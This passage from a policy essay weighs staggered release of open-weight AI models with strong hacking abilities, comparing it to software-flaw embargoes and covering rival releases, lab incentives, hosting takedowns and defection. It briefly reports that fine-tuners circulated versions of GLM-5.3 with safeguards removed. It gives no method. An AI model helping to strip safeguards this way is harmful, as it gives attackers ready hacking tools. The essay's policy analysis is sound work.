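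Now suppose a rival publishes the weights of a similar model on day 75. When a software flaw becomes public early, the finder can usually publish too, but the decision is harder when a rival releases a similar model. Commey recommends reviewing the release decision when new weights appear elsewhere, running costs fall sharply, or there is evidence that people are removing safeguards. If the rival's model is as capable and as easy to run, waiting the remaining 45 days would mainly keep the first model from defenders outside the program. The company should then release early, while vendors rush out temporary protections.

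If the rival's model is weaker or very expensive to run, waiting may still help. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommended running it on at least 64 specialized AI chips, more than most criminals have. The coordinator would need its tests ready so it could compare the two models within days. The company should also know in advance that it may release its model once the tests show that the two are equivalent. If it had to wait all 120 days while customers moved to the rival, it would be less willing to wait next time.

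### Who would care about shame or rewards?

Large laboratories are the easiest to influence, because they depend on customers, staff and governments. They also watch one another. A week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI limited its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted vendors and researchers, as Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reported. It may be harder to get these companies to end a restriction than to start one. Commey points out that controlled access protects a laboratory's revenue and its hold on users even when it does nothing for security. R Street complains in *ai makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* that Project Glasswing heavily favored large, well-known companies. A norm for these laboratories would therefore need to set an end date for restrictions and give an outsider a say in who gets early access.

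A start-up that competes on openness has more to gain from publishing. Developers build on its model and competitors' products lose value, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Criticism from a rival that keeps its models closed may work as advertising, since it confirms that the model is powerful. Praise from people closer to the company might have more effect. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* quotes a Concordia AI researcher who took Z.ai's delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. But Z.ai waited only two weeks, and persuading a start-up to wait four months would probably take money or computing time as well as praise.

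Anonymous fine-tuners have little to lose by ignoring a release norm. About a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, versions without its safeguards were circulating, according to Le Fil IA (2026), a French site summarizing another outlet's report. Some fine-tuners may want a reputation under their pseudonyms, as many hackers did, but they can earn it by removing safeguards well. But fine-tuners need someone else to publish a capable model first, so a norm can delay them by delaying the original release.

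A rule about publication dates won't deter someone willing to break a contract or the law to leak or steal weights. Protection against leaks has to come from better security and from letting fewer employees copy the weights. Giving defenders access over the internet, instead of sending them the files, also reduces the number of people who could leak the weights.

Hosting sites might restrain some people who don't care about criticism. O'Brien and colleagues list refusing to host or run a model as a step computing providers can take. Hugging Face, where Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, could refuse to host a model that met the trigger until its agreed date, and could remove leaked copies. Cloud companies could do the same for models too large for most people to run themselves.

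GitHub's removal of the Exchange exploit in 2021 shows the limits of takedowns, since the code stayed available on a competing site. People can also share weights directly, and a host can't realistically run hacking tests on every fine-tuned model that users upload. But a takedown still makes a model harder to find, which matters for casual attackers, whose numbers Commey expects to grow as access gets easier. Developers can also use licenses to put pressure on hosts. Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 requires a security review from any organization with annual revenue above $10 billion that wants to offer the model as a service. Smaller hosts are exempt, and hosting sites have their own reasons to welcome popular models.

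### What if one developer refuses?

A single developer that publishes a hazardous model can end the restraint for everyone. When a finder discloses a software flaw early, the users of one product suffer and other embargoes continue, but a published hacking model threatens every product in which it can find a flaw. If nine developers wait but an equally capable tenth does not, attackers get the ability as soon as they would have if nobody had waited. Developers who expect this have little reason to delay, so the norm may never form.

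Events in 2026 partly support the objection. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that within weeks OpenAI had a model that performed close to Mythos Preview on security tests. A Lawfare commentary called staggered access "intuitively attractive" but expected it to have little impact. The 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated holds only if attackers can't get an equivalent model from another laboratory. If Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models private for that long, until September 22, GLM-5.3 would have ended the head start 25 days early.

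Defenders of delay can answer that it needs to last only until protections are in place. In the worked example, a firm that installed the patch on day 60 is still protected from the file-name flaw when the rival publishes on day 75. Early defection therefore reduces the benefit of the delay but does not eliminate it. Few developers at any moment can build a model good enough to defect with, and the norm has to restrain them only for months.

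This answer is convincing for software that vendors can patch quickly, but much weaker for hospitals or volunteer projects that can't use the time. Another Lawfare article argues that neither Anthropic's small circle of partners nor OpenAI's broader program had a concrete plan for using access to protect the organizations most in need of protection. The answer fails for an ability such as voice imitation, because no protection would be ready when the delay ended.

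How much harm a defector causes is also uncertain. Nathan Lambert wrote on October 6 that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. The head start may have helped, the model may have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared, or attackers may have used it without anyone tracing the damage to it.

Even if every developer complied, defenders might not get a break between delays. IAPS cites a British government estimate that AI hacking abilities double every four months. With 120-day delays, a much stronger model could be starting its own delay just as the previous model became public. Vendors would have to search the same software again with each new model, and volunteer maintainers would receive another round of reports before they had finished the last.
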